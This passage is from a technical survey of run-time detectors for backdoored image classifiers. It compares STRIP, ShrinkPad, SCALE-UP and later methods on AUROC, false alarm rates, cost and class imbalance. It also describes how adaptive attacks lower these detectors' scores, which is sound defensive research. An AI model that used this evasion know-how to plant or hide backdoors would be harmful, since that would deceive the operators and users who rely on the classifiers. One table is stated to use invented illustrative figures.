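Some of the triggers must then have failed after shrinking. But in earlier tests by Li and colleagues, a network trained with the BadNets trigger in varied positions still responded to it in every image after ShrinkPad. A label comparison would have flagged none of those images, and its AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5. The PhysicalBA networks of Guo and colleagues had probably learned less variation, so an attacker who trained with more could push ShrinkPad's AUROC below 0.631.

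### Triggers across the whole image

On CIFAR-10, TUAP is the only image-wide trigger on which ShrinkPad beats the other two detectors. The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker computes pixel by pixel, and a shift of a few pixels misaligns most of it. Li and colleagues had already found that ShrinkPad disabled a similar pattern in most cases. STRIP does badly because it blends a second image over the whole pattern, weakening it everywhere, whereas a corner patch often overlaps only plain background in the second image.

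SCALE-UP scored 0.816, between the other two. Clipping probably erases the pattern in bright areas, while multiplication strengthens it in dark ones, so the outcome would vary from image to image. ShrinkPad led here, but on VGG-19 SCALE-UP scored higher, at 0.858 to ShrinkPad's 0.831.

STRIP and ShrinkPad are both close to chance on WaNet, though probably for different reasons. WaNet's trigger is a slight bend in the image's lines. When STRIP blends the image with an unbent one, the bent lines lose contrast and are overlaid with straight ones, so the network becomes as uncertain as it would for a clean blend. ShrinkPad shifts the bent lines without straightening them. The network can still recognise the bend, and the label holds about as often as a clean image's label.

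ISSBA's near-chance values are harder to interpret. ShrinkPad's AUROC of 0.513 means that triggered and clean images got similar scores. The trigger may have survived in most cases, or failed about as often as clean images lost their label. DeepSweep, another baseline in the comparison, combines noise removal with several image transformations and reached 0.729 on ISSBA but only 0.506 on WaNet. This suggests that some alterations affect ISSBA's hidden pattern differently from the visible image, and that shrinking and padding are poorly suited to detecting it.

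Guo and colleagues attribute both failures to the assumption that a trigger is static or the same for every image. This explanation fits ISSBA, but it fits WaNet less well because WaNet applies the same warp each time and only the resulting pixel changes differ.

SCALE-UP detects both attacks, scoring 0.918 on WaNet and 0.945 on ISSBA. Brightening an image leaves a bent line in the same place unless clipping erases it, so some of WaNet's trigger should remain. It is unclear why SCALE-UP also works on ISSBA.

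### Backdoors that need a particular class

Guo and colleagues also compared the detectors on source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images from chosen classes. They again used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with ResNet-34.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: ordinary BadNets | CIFAR-10: source-specific | Tiny ImageNet: ordinary BadNets | Tiny ImageNet: source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
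| STRIP | 0.989 | 0.617 | 0.959 | 0.601 |
| ShrinkPad | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Of the three detectors, only STRIP performs worse, because it is the only one that mixes in content from other classes. The images that ShrinkPad shrinks and SCALE-UP overexposes contain only their own content and the trigger.

A backdoor's need for a source class cannot really make ShrinkPad less effective. If shrinking made the source class unrecognisable, the backdoor would stop working and the label would change, which ShrinkPad treats as suspicious. The same label change would cause SCALE-UP to miss the attack.

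DeepSweep was also nearly unaffected, at 0.967 and 0.951. Guo and colleagues write that SCALE-UP outperforms all the baselines in this test, but on Tiny ImageNet only the version that uses clean images does, with a score of 0.971.

### How far to trust the comparison

Guo and colleagues were testing their own detector, SCALE-UP, against older ones. They used the official code for STRIP and ShrinkPad, which reduces the risk that they implemented either one badly, and one of ShrinkPad's designers also worked on SCALE-UP. But they studied how SCALE-UP's brightness factors affect its results on the same six attacks, and they report no similar search for STRIP's best number of blends or ShrinkPad's best amount of shrinkage. They give a single AUROC per attack with no measure of spread, so a gap as small as 0.971 against 0.969 doesn't show that one detector is better. The gap of more than 0.4 on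 ISSBA is far too large to come from chance variation in one training run.

The averages depend on which attacks are included. WaNet and ISSBA make up a third of the test, and without them the CIFAR-10 averages would be 0.893 for STRIP, 0.852 for ShrinkPad and 0.926 for SCALE-UP. No one knows how often real attackers would use each kind of trigger, so the results for each attack are more useful than the averages.

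Guo and colleagues trained without additional data augmentation for every attack except PhysicalBA. This probably helps SCALE-UP, but it could help or hurt ShrinkPad. Without random shifts in training, the model's predictions on clean images change more easily, which causes false alarms, but the trigger also remains dependent on its exact position.

Because WaNet and ISSBA can make CIFAR-10 networks oversensitive to noise, Guo and colleagues adjusted the training for their ablation study and for the version of SCALE-UP that uses clean images. Yet the two versions of SCALE-UP have identical AUROCs in six of the 18 combinations of attack, dataset and network, which would be unlikely if they had been tested on different networks. It is therefore unclear which networks produced the WaNet and ISSBA results. This matters because a network that is oversensitive to unfamiliar images would also tend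 to change its labels for clean images when they are brightened, which would make SCALE-UP look more effective than it is.

### Tests by people with no detector to promote

In *TROJANZOO* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues built a common platform for backdoor attacks and defences and tested STRIP on it. They did not include ShrinkPad, and SCALE-UP did not exist yet. They trained ten backdoored networks for each attack and setting, and used 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per network. They fixed the false alarm rate at 5% and measured the share of triggered images that each detector caught.

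| Attack | STRIP | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% | 29% |
| TrojanNN | 13% | 23% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 34% | 29% |
| Targeted Backdoor | 27% | 36% |
| Latent Backdoor | 91% | 29% |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 10% | 64% |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 7% | 28% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | 99% | 29% |

NEO covers parts of the image to find one that changes the prediction when covered. Like ShrinkPad, it treats a changed prediction as suspicious.

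STRIP's 7% on BadNets is barely more than the 5% it would catch by flagging images at random, and it conflicts with the 0.989 that Guo and colleagues report. The different measures cannot explain this. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. If the detection rate is only 7% at 5% false alarms, the curve cannot rise above 0.07 before that point, and it cannot rise above 1 after it. The area is therefore at most

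0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.954

By the same reasoning, an AUROC of 0.989 implies a detection rate of at least 78% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The two studies' tests of STRIP must have differed in some important way, such as the blending weights, the strength of the backdoor or the training of the network.

The original STRIP tests and *NCCR* (2025) both found that STRIP separated small patches on CIFAR-10 well, so Pang and colleagues' result is the exception, but it shows that STRIP can fail on the simplest attack. STRIP can fail even when the attack success rate is high. TrojanNN, which tunes its trigger to excite chosen neurons, succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images before any defence, yet STRIP caught only 13% of them. STRIP did well against Latent Backdoor and Input-Model Co-optimization, and Pang and colleagues conclude that those attacks' triggers dominate the blended images.

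Their platform also includes a method similar to ShrinkPad that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, which blurs the image without moving it. In the revised version of the paper, *TrojanZoo*, this lowered the success rate of BadNets by only 2.2 percentage points. It lowered the success rate of Targeted Backdoor by 67.8 points, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across networks, even though that attack trains the network on triggers in random positions. A trigger that tolerates movement may therefore still be sensitive to blur.

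*BackdoorBench* (2024) addresses the same lack of common conditions, which it says leads to unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions. It implements 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code base. The defences include two versions of STRIP, one that screens inputs during use and one that screens a training set, so a STRIP score from the benchmark means little unless the version is stated. In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues still listed the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks as an open problem.

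### A 2026 retest of ShrinkPad

*Kill it with FIRE* tested ShrinkPad on networks trained with BackdoorBench's default settings. The paper proposes a competing repair method, so it isn't a neutral benchmark. It measures how many triggered images recover their correct label rather than how many a detector would flag. This still gives a lower bound for detection, because a detector that compares labels before and after ShrinkPad would flag every image whose label ShrinkPad corrected.

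For WaNet on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, accuracy on triggered images rose from 3.9% to 65.6%. At least 61.7% of the images must therefore have changed label. If ShrinkPad changed the labels of 20% of clean images, an assumed figure, its AUROC would be at least

(1 + 0.617 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.71

That is well above the 0.531 reported by Guo and colleagues, so ShrinkPad does not always fail against WaNet. Results were weaker with other networks. By the same calculation, only 39.9% of the images are certain to change label with a 34-layer network, and only 34.6% on GTSRB.

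The paper also tested InputAware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. ShrinkPad changed the label of at least 52% of InputAware's triggered images in each of the three combinations of network and dataset. Shrinking can therefore disrupt triggers that differ from image to image, which suggests that ISSBA's resistance in the 2023 test had some further cause.

For the Blended attack on GTSRB, only 4.1% of the triggered images had the correct label after ShrinkPad. This gives a loose bound on how many images lost the target label, because the rest may have kept it or received another wrong label.

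### Running ShrinkPad beside a stability test

STRIP and SCALE-UP flag an image if its predicted label stays the same under perturbation, while ShrinkPad flags it if the label changes, so they should miss different triggers. If a defender combines ShrinkPad with one of the other two and rejects any image that either one flags, a trigger can evade detection only if it still works after being moved but stops working when the image is blended (for STRIP) or brightened (for SCALE-UP).

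Combining STRIP with ShrinkPad would cover PhysicalBA, which STRIP detects, and improve on STRIP's result for TUAP. It would help little against WaNet and ISSBA, because both detectors were near chance on them in the 2023 test. SCALE-UP and ShrinkPad complement each other better, because SCALE-UP does well on the three attacks that ShrinkPad handles poorly, and ShrinkPad is stronger on TUAP. Combining them would still probably bring a modest gain on these attacks. Even choosing the better of the two for each attack on CIFAR-10, which no defender could do in practice, would raise the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.938.

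The pair might be more useful against attacks outside the six. Guo and colleagues designed an attack to defeat SCALE-UP using a BadNets patch, which may well still depend on its position. If so, ShrinkPad could catch it, but they tried only random noise as a second test.

Combining ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP also adds false alarms. If each flags 5% of clean images, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The overlap is probably small, because ShrinkPad wrongly flags clean images whose labels change easily, while SCALE-UP wrongly flags those whose labels hardly ever change. The total would then be close to 10%, so a fair trial should compare the pair with a single detector that also flags 10% of clean images.

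The defender could instead flag an image only if both tests flag it. Few clean images should keep their label when overexposed but lose it after a small shift, so false alarms would be rare. This rule would work well against fixed-patch attacks such as BadNets but would miss most PhysicalBA triggers.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of ShrinkPad combined with STRIP or SCALE-UP under either rule. The closest evidence is Pang and colleagues' table, which includes STRIP and NEO, two detectors that look for opposite signs. STRIP caught 99% of the triggered images of Input-Model Co-optimization and NEO caught 29%. For Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, the figures were 10% and 64%. The second attack adds a module that has to recognise the trigger exactly, so small changes disable it. On these two attacks, each detector caught most of the images where the other did badly. However, both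 did badly on BadNets, TrojanNN and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, and Pang and colleagues did not measure how many images at least one of the two caught.

Pang and colleagues tested STRIP together with ABS, which inspects a network for abnormal neurons. An attack adapted to STRIP lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points in one setting. ABS still found signs of a backdoor in the adapted network, and they argue that the adaptation made the network easier for ABS to expose. However, ABS reported all ten classes as infected, and it needs access to the network's neurons, which customers who rent a classifier don't have.

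Abbasi and colleagues also recommend layered defences, partly because triggers that depend on the input or still work after the image is transformed can get past tests that alter the image. *Kill it with FIRE* proposes a different kind of layering, in which a detector such as SCALE-UP flags suspicious images and a second method corrects their labels. The paper's own correction method changes the network's internal representation of the image, and improves as more flagged images arrive.

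The paper simulated a detector that wrongly flags some clean images. When all the flagged images contained triggers, the method gave the correct label to 72.8% of them by the tenth image, averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The figure was 71.6% when a tenth of the flagged images were clean, and 68.5% when a fifth were. If attacks are rare, clean images can make up far more than a fifth of what a detector flags.

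## False alarms, cost and what a flagged input says about the model

Researchers usually test a detector on about as many triggered images as clean ones. Gao and colleagues, for example, used 2,000 of each for STRIP. On such a set, a detector that catches 99% of triggered images and flags 1% of clean ones raises 2,000 alarms, of which 20 are false. Attacks are likely to be much rarer in real use, and most of the same detector's alarms would then be false.

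### When attacks are rare

Suppose a classifier receives one million inputs, of which 100 carry a trigger. A detector with a 99% detection rate catches 99 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. That makes 10,098 alarms, and slightly under 1% of them are real. If the false alarm rate is 20%, there are 200,079 alarms, and about 0.05% of them are real.

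If a share π of inputs is triggered, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

For half the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to be about 0.01%. Published tests are too small to show that a detector achieves a rate that low. Even if a detector flags none of 2,000 clean images, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 1,500 false alarms per million inputs.

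AUROC hides this problem because it covers all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, including many that no operator would accept. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector that catches nothing at a 1% false alarm rate can still have an AUROC of almost 0.99.

A person who needs ten seconds to check an alarm would spend 28 hours on the 10,098 alarms and 556 hours on the 200,079 alarms. If the operator blocks flagged inputs automatically, a 20% false alarm rate would deny service to one honest user in five.

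### False alarm rates in a 2026 retest

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP and SCALE-UP against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and reported detection and false alarm rates instead of AUROC. They used balanced data and data in which one class had up to 200 times as many images as each of the other nine. All the backdoors had success rates above 90%. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent. "Imbalanced" means a ratio of 100 to 1, and the last row averages all ten attacks.

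| Attack | STRIP, balanced | STRIP, imbalanced | SCALE-UP, balanced | SCALE-UP, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.5 / 10.3 | 49.5 / 22.4 | 100 / 19.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 |
| Blended | 84.4 / 15.6 | 37.6 / 29.1 | 77.1 / 20.1 | 52.0 / 41.8 |
| TrojanNN | 33.1 / 11.0 | 12.0 / 17.4 | 67.4 / 18.8 | 52.1 / 20.2 |
| SIG | 94.3 / 22.1 | 42.2 / 31.1 | 98.8 / 32.3 | 48.9 / 10.8 |
| ISSBA | 48.6 / 19.7 | 18.2 / 20.6 | 92.5 / 21.2 | 63.7 / 32.9 |
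| WaNet | 13.3 / 29.9 | 7.9 / 16.2 | 84.2 / 19.9 | 50.1 / 24.6 |
| Narcissus | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.5 | 67.3 / 19.5 | 19.8 / 17.4 |
| Average | 57.1 / 16.6 | 24.3 / 21.0 | 79.3 / 21.2 | 53.4 / 28.8 |

On balanced data, SCALE-UP flagged every BadNets image but also 19.3% of the clean ones. These rates are compatible with the AUROC of 0.971 that Guo and colleagues report for the same attack. On imbalanced data, STRIP flagged triggered images hardly more often than clean ones on average, and it flagged ISSBA and WaNet images less often than clean ones.

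These figures come from screening a training set for poisoned images, so they do not directly measure performance on live traffic. Lin and colleagues trained a preliminary network on the suspect data and then ran each training image through the detector. Because the network had already seen the images, it may have been unusually sure of them. That would lower the entropy of clean images under STRIP and help them keep their labels under SCALE-UP. Both effects make false alarms more likely, so both detectors might raise fewer of them on new images.

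Results for RPP, the paper's own rival detector, also suggest that training images cause more false alarms. Lin and colleagues used 100 clean images to set its threshold for an expected false alarm rate of at most 6%. On other clean images from the same held-back pool, they report a rate of 4.0% to 5.5%. In the main test on balanced data, the rate ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% depending on the attack. The 6% limit holds only if the clean images used to set the threshold resemble those being inspected, and training images may not.

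### Why imbalance hurts

When CIFAR-10 is imbalanced at a ratio of 100 to 1, the large class has 5,000 training images and each of the others has 50, so the large class makes up 92% of the data. A network trained on this data tends to predict the large class when it is unsure. Clean images of that class therefore keep their label when SCALE-UP overexposes them, so SCALE-UP flags them.

Lin and colleagues explain that clean images from classes with few training images can have low entropy under STRIP, which makes its entropy threshold unreliable. The problem may be worse if the defender's clean images, which STRIP blends into each input, are as imbalanced as the training data. Most blends of a large-class image then combine two pictures of the same class, and the network can remain confident.

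The large class is also the likely target label. In the attacks that Lin and colleagues consider, the attacker relabels images from small classes as the large one, because the network's existing bias helps the backdoor. On MNIST with strong imbalance, poisoning 0.3% of the training images gave the attack a success rate above 95%. A defender who raised fewer alarms for the large class would therefore also let more triggered images through.

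Imbalance can change a detector's behaviour abruptly. Against BadNets on MNIST, SCALE-UP caught 98.9% of triggered digits with 17.5% false alarms at an imbalance ratio of 2 to 1. At 100 to 1, it caught all the triggered digits but also flagged 84.3% of clean ones. At 200 to 1, it flagged almost nothing and caught only 0.1% of triggered digits. Lin and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original SCALE-UP paper and did not adjust them for imbalance.

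### Choosing a false alarm rate

STRIP's entropy score is continuous, so a defender can set the threshold almost anywhere in its range. The original method fits a normal curve to the scores of clean images, but the defender can instead use one of those scores as the threshold. If the threshold is the kth lowest of n clean scores, a new clean image has a probability of k / (n + 1) of scoring at or below it. Lin and colleagues set RPP's threshold this way.

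With 100 clean images, setting the threshold at the sixth-lowest score gives an expected false alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%. The actual rate varies from one set of 100 images to another, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. The lowest rate the defender can aim for with 100 images is 1/101, about 1%. Aiming for the 0.01% needed in the example of one million inputs would take about 10,000 clean images.

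With SCALE-UP, more clean images give a better estimate of the false alarm rate, but five brightness factors still allow only six possible scores. The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Flag an image if it keeps its label in | Clean images flagged | Triggered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| all 5 copies | 10% | 80% |
| at least 4 | 18% | 92% |
| at least 3 | 28% | 96% |
| at least 2 | 40% | 98% |
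| at least 1 | 60% | 99% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.914 but no setting with a false alarm rate between 0 and 10%. The AUROC does not show this gap because it counts each tie as half, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. To reach a 1% false alarm rate, the operator would have to flag a random tenth of the images that keep their label in all five copies, and would catch only 8% of the triggered images.

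Extra scaling factors help less than one might expect, because multiplying an image's pixel values by 10 gives much the same picture as multiplying them by 9 or 11. The labels usually agree, so the most stable clean images still tie with triggered ones for the top score. Correcting for each class's average stability produces more distinct scores overall, but when there is one target class, successfully triggered inputs all receive the same label and still have only six possible scores.

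If the service returns probabilities, the defender can avoid most ties by averaging the probability of the original label over the brightened copies. ShrinkPad's scores are coarse too, since K random positions give only K + 1 possible values.

### Queries, running time and price

The three detectors need different amounts of access and different numbers of queries.

| | STRIP | ShrinkPad | SCALE-UP |
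|---|---|---|---|
| Extra queries per input | 10 to 100 | 1, or more for a graded score | 5 |
| Output needed | class probabilities | label | label |
| Clean images needed | yes, for blending and for the threshold | no | no, or about 100 per class for the corrected version |

Gao and colleagues timed STRIP with ten blends on GTSRB road signs, using a small 20-layer network. Detection took 6.1 milliseconds, almost all of it spent predicting the ten blends, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for ordinary inference. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP made inference on CIFAR-10 about 5% slower. In their comparison on the same hardware, only ShrinkPad was faster than SCALE-UP.

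The STRIP and SCALE-UP figures measure different things. STRIP's 6.1 milliseconds is the time for detection alone. If detection ran after the ordinary prediction, the total would be 10.8 milliseconds, or 2.3 times the time for prediction alone. SCALE-UP's 5% is the increase in total time when the original image and its brightened copies go through the network together. The two tests also used different networks, graphics processors and numbers of copies.

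Both results depend on spare capacity. A graphics processor that handles one small image at a time leaves most of its circuits idle, so a few more images add little delay. A busy server that already fills its batches lacks that spare capacity. SCALE-UP, which runs about six images per input, could then cut the number of inputs the server handles per second to about a sixth. STRIP with ten blends runs eleven and could cut it to about an eleventh.

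A customer who pays per image pays full price for every copy, even when the copies are processed together. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 images, classifying one million inputs costs $1,000. ShrinkPad with one random position would raise this to $2,000, SCALE-UP to $6,000 and STRIP with ten blends to $11,000. With the 100 blends that Gao and colleagues used in their main tests, STRIP would cost $101,000.

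SCALE-UP needs fewer queries if the defender sends the copies one at a time and stops once the outcome is certain. If an image is flagged only when at least four of five copies keep its label, the defender can accept it after two copies have received a different label. Many clean images would then need only two or three extra queries, but the answer would take longer because the queries would no longer run in parallel.

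### From a flagged input to a verdict on the model

Gao and colleagues write that detecting a triggered input also makes it "very likely" that the model has a backdoor. An input can trigger a backdoor only if the model has one, but an alarm does not establish that the input carries a trigger, because a network without a backdoor also produces false alarms.

In the example with a 1% false alarm rate, a network without a backdoor would produce about 10,000 alarms per million inputs and the backdoored one 10,098. If alarms on different clean inputs are independent, the number of alarms has a standard deviation of about 100, so the difference is too small to notice. A single alarm is only about 1% more likely with the backdoored network, so it provides almost no evidence about which network the operator has.

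An input's score can be far more informative than the fact that it was flagged. On the CIFAR-10 network with trigger b, triggered images had far lower STRIP scores than any clean image. A score of 10⁻⁹ there is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, but a score just under the threshold of 0.28 is not. SCALE-UP cannot make this distinction when clean and triggered images tie at the highest score.

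The labels of flagged inputs also help distinguish attacks from false alarms, because the model gives most triggered inputs the target label. If 9,999 false alarms are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. Another 99 alarms for one label would then stand out. Some classes produce more false alarms than others, though, so the operator has to compare each label's alarm count with its usual count on images known to be clean.

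Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tried to turn SCALE-UP into a test of the whole model. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority pays a company to train a network and then checks whether the company has added a backdoor. The study covers semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of natural image outside the network's task rather than to an added pattern. For example, one network learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse".

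Because the authority has no examples of the backdoor images, Berta and colleagues computed SCALE-UP scores for ordinary training images, test images or images generated from the network. They reduced each network's scores to their average, median, standard deviation or maximum, and classified the network by whether that number passed a threshold. Each test used 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks.

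Berta and colleagues measured success with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored networks caught plus the share of clean networks accepted, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect test gives 1. SCALE-UP's J ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 over 18 combinations of dataset, training method and image source. The best result corresponds to 21 correct verdicts out of 28. Their method, which compares the suspect network with reference networks trained by the authority, reached a J of 1.

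With 28 networks, J must be at least 0.36 to beat guessing at the 5% significance level, and only five of the 18 results reached that. Even these results are biased in SCALE-UP's favor, because Berta and colleagues reported the best way of combining the scores in each case and chose the threshold on the same networks they tested.

The poor results are unsurprising because SCALE-UP relies on a difference between triggered and clean inputs, and the authority had no triggered ones. The study does not show how well pooled scores would reveal a backdoor with a patch trigger, or how much an operator could learn from real traffic that includes attacks. It left out STRIP because STRIP is similar to SCALE-UP.

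### After an alarm

An operator can withhold the prediction for a flagged input and send the image to a person or to a second network from an independent source. The reviewer checks whether the predicted label fits the image and doesn't need to find the trigger, which may be invisible. If the original network is accurate, most false alarms will have the correct label. A wrong label may still be an ordinary mistake, but several unrelated images with the same wrong label suggest a backdoor.

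When there are too many alarms to review, a second detector can filter them. If ShrinkPad also flagged 95% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, the 10,098 alarms would fall to about 1,094, of which 94 would be real. The share of real alarms would rise from 1% to 8.6%. This second check suits cases where review time is the main constraint, because it misses triggers that still work after being shifted.

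Flagged inputs are worth keeping, and a record of who sent them can help trace an attacker. Once a reviewer has confirmed some triggered images, the operator can measure the detector's miss rate on them and adjust the threshold. These images may also help with source-specific backdoors, which STRIP otherwise misses. Gao and colleagues found that, on a network with such a backdoor, the entropy scores of clean and triggered images had visibly different distributions, and they suggest that a defender with triggered samples could use the difference.

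Blocking individual inputs does not remove the backdoor, and Guo and colleagues warn that SCALE-UP cannot recover the trigger. An operator who has the weights can inspect and repair the network or retrain it on data from a trusted source. A customer who rents the classifier can only report the evidence to the provider or stop using the service.

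## Later detectors built to fix these weaknesses

Between 2023 and 2025, several groups published detectors designed to fix specific weaknesses in STRIP and SCALE-UP. TeCo tests each image with 15 kinds of corruption instead of a single type of alteration. MSPC brightens the image as SCALE-UP does, but only in the area likely to contain the trigger. IBD-PSC scales up the network's parameters instead of the image's pixel values. TED++ tracks the image's representation through the network's layers without altering the image or the network. TeCo needs no more access than SCALE-UP, while the other three need access to the network itself.

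### TeCo: damaging an image in 15 ways

STRIP and SCALE-UP assume that a trigger survives one particular alteration, and ShrinkPad assumes that it doesn't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, avoided having to choose. They found that triggered images withstand some kinds of damage very well and others badly, while clean images hold up about equally well under most kinds. TeCo measures this unevenness:

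1. Record the network's label for the incoming image.
2. Apply one of 15 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur or compression, at severities 1 to 5 until the label changes.
3. Write down the severity at which it changed, or 6 if it never did.
4. Do the same for the other corruptions, and compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers.
5. Flag the image if the standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

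Suppose a test uses only five corruptions, and a clean image's predicted label first changes at severities 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviation is 0.63. A triggered image that keeps its label at every severity of three corruptions, but loses it at the lowest severity of the other two, has the values 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.45.

An image whose label never changes has a standard deviation of 0, so TeCo accepts it. This avoids the false alarms that SCALE-UP raises on clean images that stay recognisable under any alteration. But TeCo would also accept an image whose trigger withstood all 15 corruptions, and STRIP and SCALE-UP are best at catching such robust triggers.

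Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets, and TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, it ranged from 0.868 to 0.953, while STRIP averaged 0.584. STRIP's results depended heavily on the network. Against the Input-aware attack, which uses image-specific triggers, STRIP scored 0.421 with a convolutional network on 200 ImageNet classes and 0.944 with a transformer.

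TeCo needs up to 75 extra queries per image, compared with five for SCALE-UP. At $1 per 1,000 queries, classifying and checking a million inputs could cost $76,000. Using only the lowest severity cuts the extra queries to 15. When Liu and colleagues varied the maximum severity from 1 to 5, the average AUROC hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but changed more on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

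TeCo can compute its score without clean images, but a defender who has none must guess the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a threshold of 1 throughout. With a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, only 65% of the verdicts were right, even though the average AUROC was 0.969. On GTSRB, 92% were right. TeCo may therefore be much less accurate for a defender without clean images than its AUROC implies.

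An adaptive attack can also make the effect of the corruptions more even. With ISSBA on CIFAR-10, this lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 92%. On GTSRB and CIFAR-100, however, TeCo's AUROC was still above 0.91 against the adapted ISSBA, and the adapted BadNets backdoor, at the same setting, worked on only 30% of triggered images.

In later tests, TeCo detected some ordinary attacks poorly. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.675 against Blended and 0.748 against PhysicalBA. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found an adapted version ineffective against backdoors in segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. In the audio tests of *STEP* (2026), TeCo's average AUROC was 0.228, so triggered recordings usually withstood corruption more evenly than clean ones, the reverse of what TeCo assumes.

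### MSPC: brightening only part of the image

In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the poisoned images in a training set without using clean images or a manually set threshold. They started from SCALE-UP's score, SPC, and examined the images on which it was wrong.

Some triggered images had low scores because clipping had erased the trigger. In one CIFAR-10 example, the Blended trigger had practically disappeared when the pixel values were multiplied by 7. Some clean images had high scores because their main object was dark, so it kept its structure after multiplication. In a few cases the picture vanished, but the network still gave it the original label.

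Their method, mask-aware SPC or MSPC, changes the image before multiplying it:

x_m = (x − τ)m

Here τ is a small constant, and the mask m has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. A good mask keeps the part of the trigger that affects the prediction and removes the ordinary content, so the model stops predicting the original label for clean images. The mask can also prevent clipping. With τ = 0.05 and m = 0.1, a white pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.095, and multiplying by 9 raises it only to 0.855, below the maximum of 1.

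MSPC then brightens the masked image by factors from 2 to 12. It scores each copy +1 if the copy keeps the original image's label and −1 if it doesn't, and flags the image if the average score is above 0. With this built-in threshold, MSPC flags an image only when at least six of the 11 copies keep the label.

Pal and colleagues alternate between finding the mask and finding the poisoned images, because each step depends on the other. They adjust one mask for all the images that currently look poisoned, so that the masked and brightened copies keep their original predictions. A penalty keeps the mask small. They then score the whole dataset again and update the list of suspects. The method requires access to the network and a collection that contains many triggered images, so a customer who sends single images to a rented classifier cannot use it as published.

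On CIFAR-10, the mask raised the AUROC from 0.503 to 0.953 for Blended and from 0.726 to 0.933 for WaNet. MSPC beat plain SPC on all eight attacks, but STRIP beat MSPC on six of them. MSPC has the higher average, 0.894 to 0.846, only because STRIP scored 0.138 on Adaptive-Blend, which poisoned 0.3% of the images. Without that attack, STRIP averages 0.947 and MSPC 0.893. MSPC's lowest score was 0.575 on DFST, an attack in the network's deeper features.

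MSPC's built-in threshold gave false alarm rates of 10–16% on CIFAR-10 but below 1% on Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On that subset, MSPC found 93.5% of the images poisoned by the Blended attack. Pal and colleagues removed every image it flagged and trained a new network on the rest, but the backdoor still worked 89.3% of the time. A miss rate that would let only 6.5% of triggered inputs through at run time can therefore leave the backdoor almost intact when the detector is used to filter training data.

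### IBD-PSC: amplifying the network

A prediction depends on the network's weights as well as the pixels, and weights have no maximum value. Hou and colleagues therefore avoid clipping by amplifying the network. They use its batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through the network and then rescale them:

b = γ(a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here a is the incoming signal, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β in training. Multiplying both by 1.5 makes the output b 1.5 times as large.

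Amplifying a single layer did not work reliably. In a network backdoored by Adaptive-Patch, an attack designed to evade detection, multiplying the first such layer by 100,000 moved only 0.4% of clean images to the target class. Amplifying every layer failed too, with an AUROC of 0.224 against Label-Consistent. IBD-PSC therefore chooses the layers with the help of 100 clean images:

1. Amplify the last batch-normalisation layer by 1.5 and measure the error on the clean images.
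2. Add the layer before it, then the next, until the error exceeds 60%. Call the number of amplified layers k.
3. Make five copies of the network, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
4. For each incoming image, average the probabilities that the five copies give to the original network's label, and flag the image if the average is above 0.9.

On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.972 to 1.000 for seven attacks, including Blended, WaNet and ISSBA. They also trained networks to classify clean images correctly under amplification. For these networks, the selection procedure increased the number of amplified layers, k, from 10 to 15 out of 20, and the AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 11 of 12 tests.

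One explanation comes from a theorem that models the features of each class as a normal distribution. According to the theorem, the target class must have the widest distribution, because the backdoor sends triggered images of every class there. Far from the centre, a wider distribution is always higher than a narrower one. If two bell curves have the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the narrow one is twice as high in the middle, but at a distance of 5 the wide one is about 5,900 times as high. Amplification pushes features outwards, so clean images move into the target class while triggered images stay there.

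By this reasoning, clean images from the target class should keep their label and cause false alarms. Hou and colleagues measured false alarm rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, separately for the target class and the other classes.

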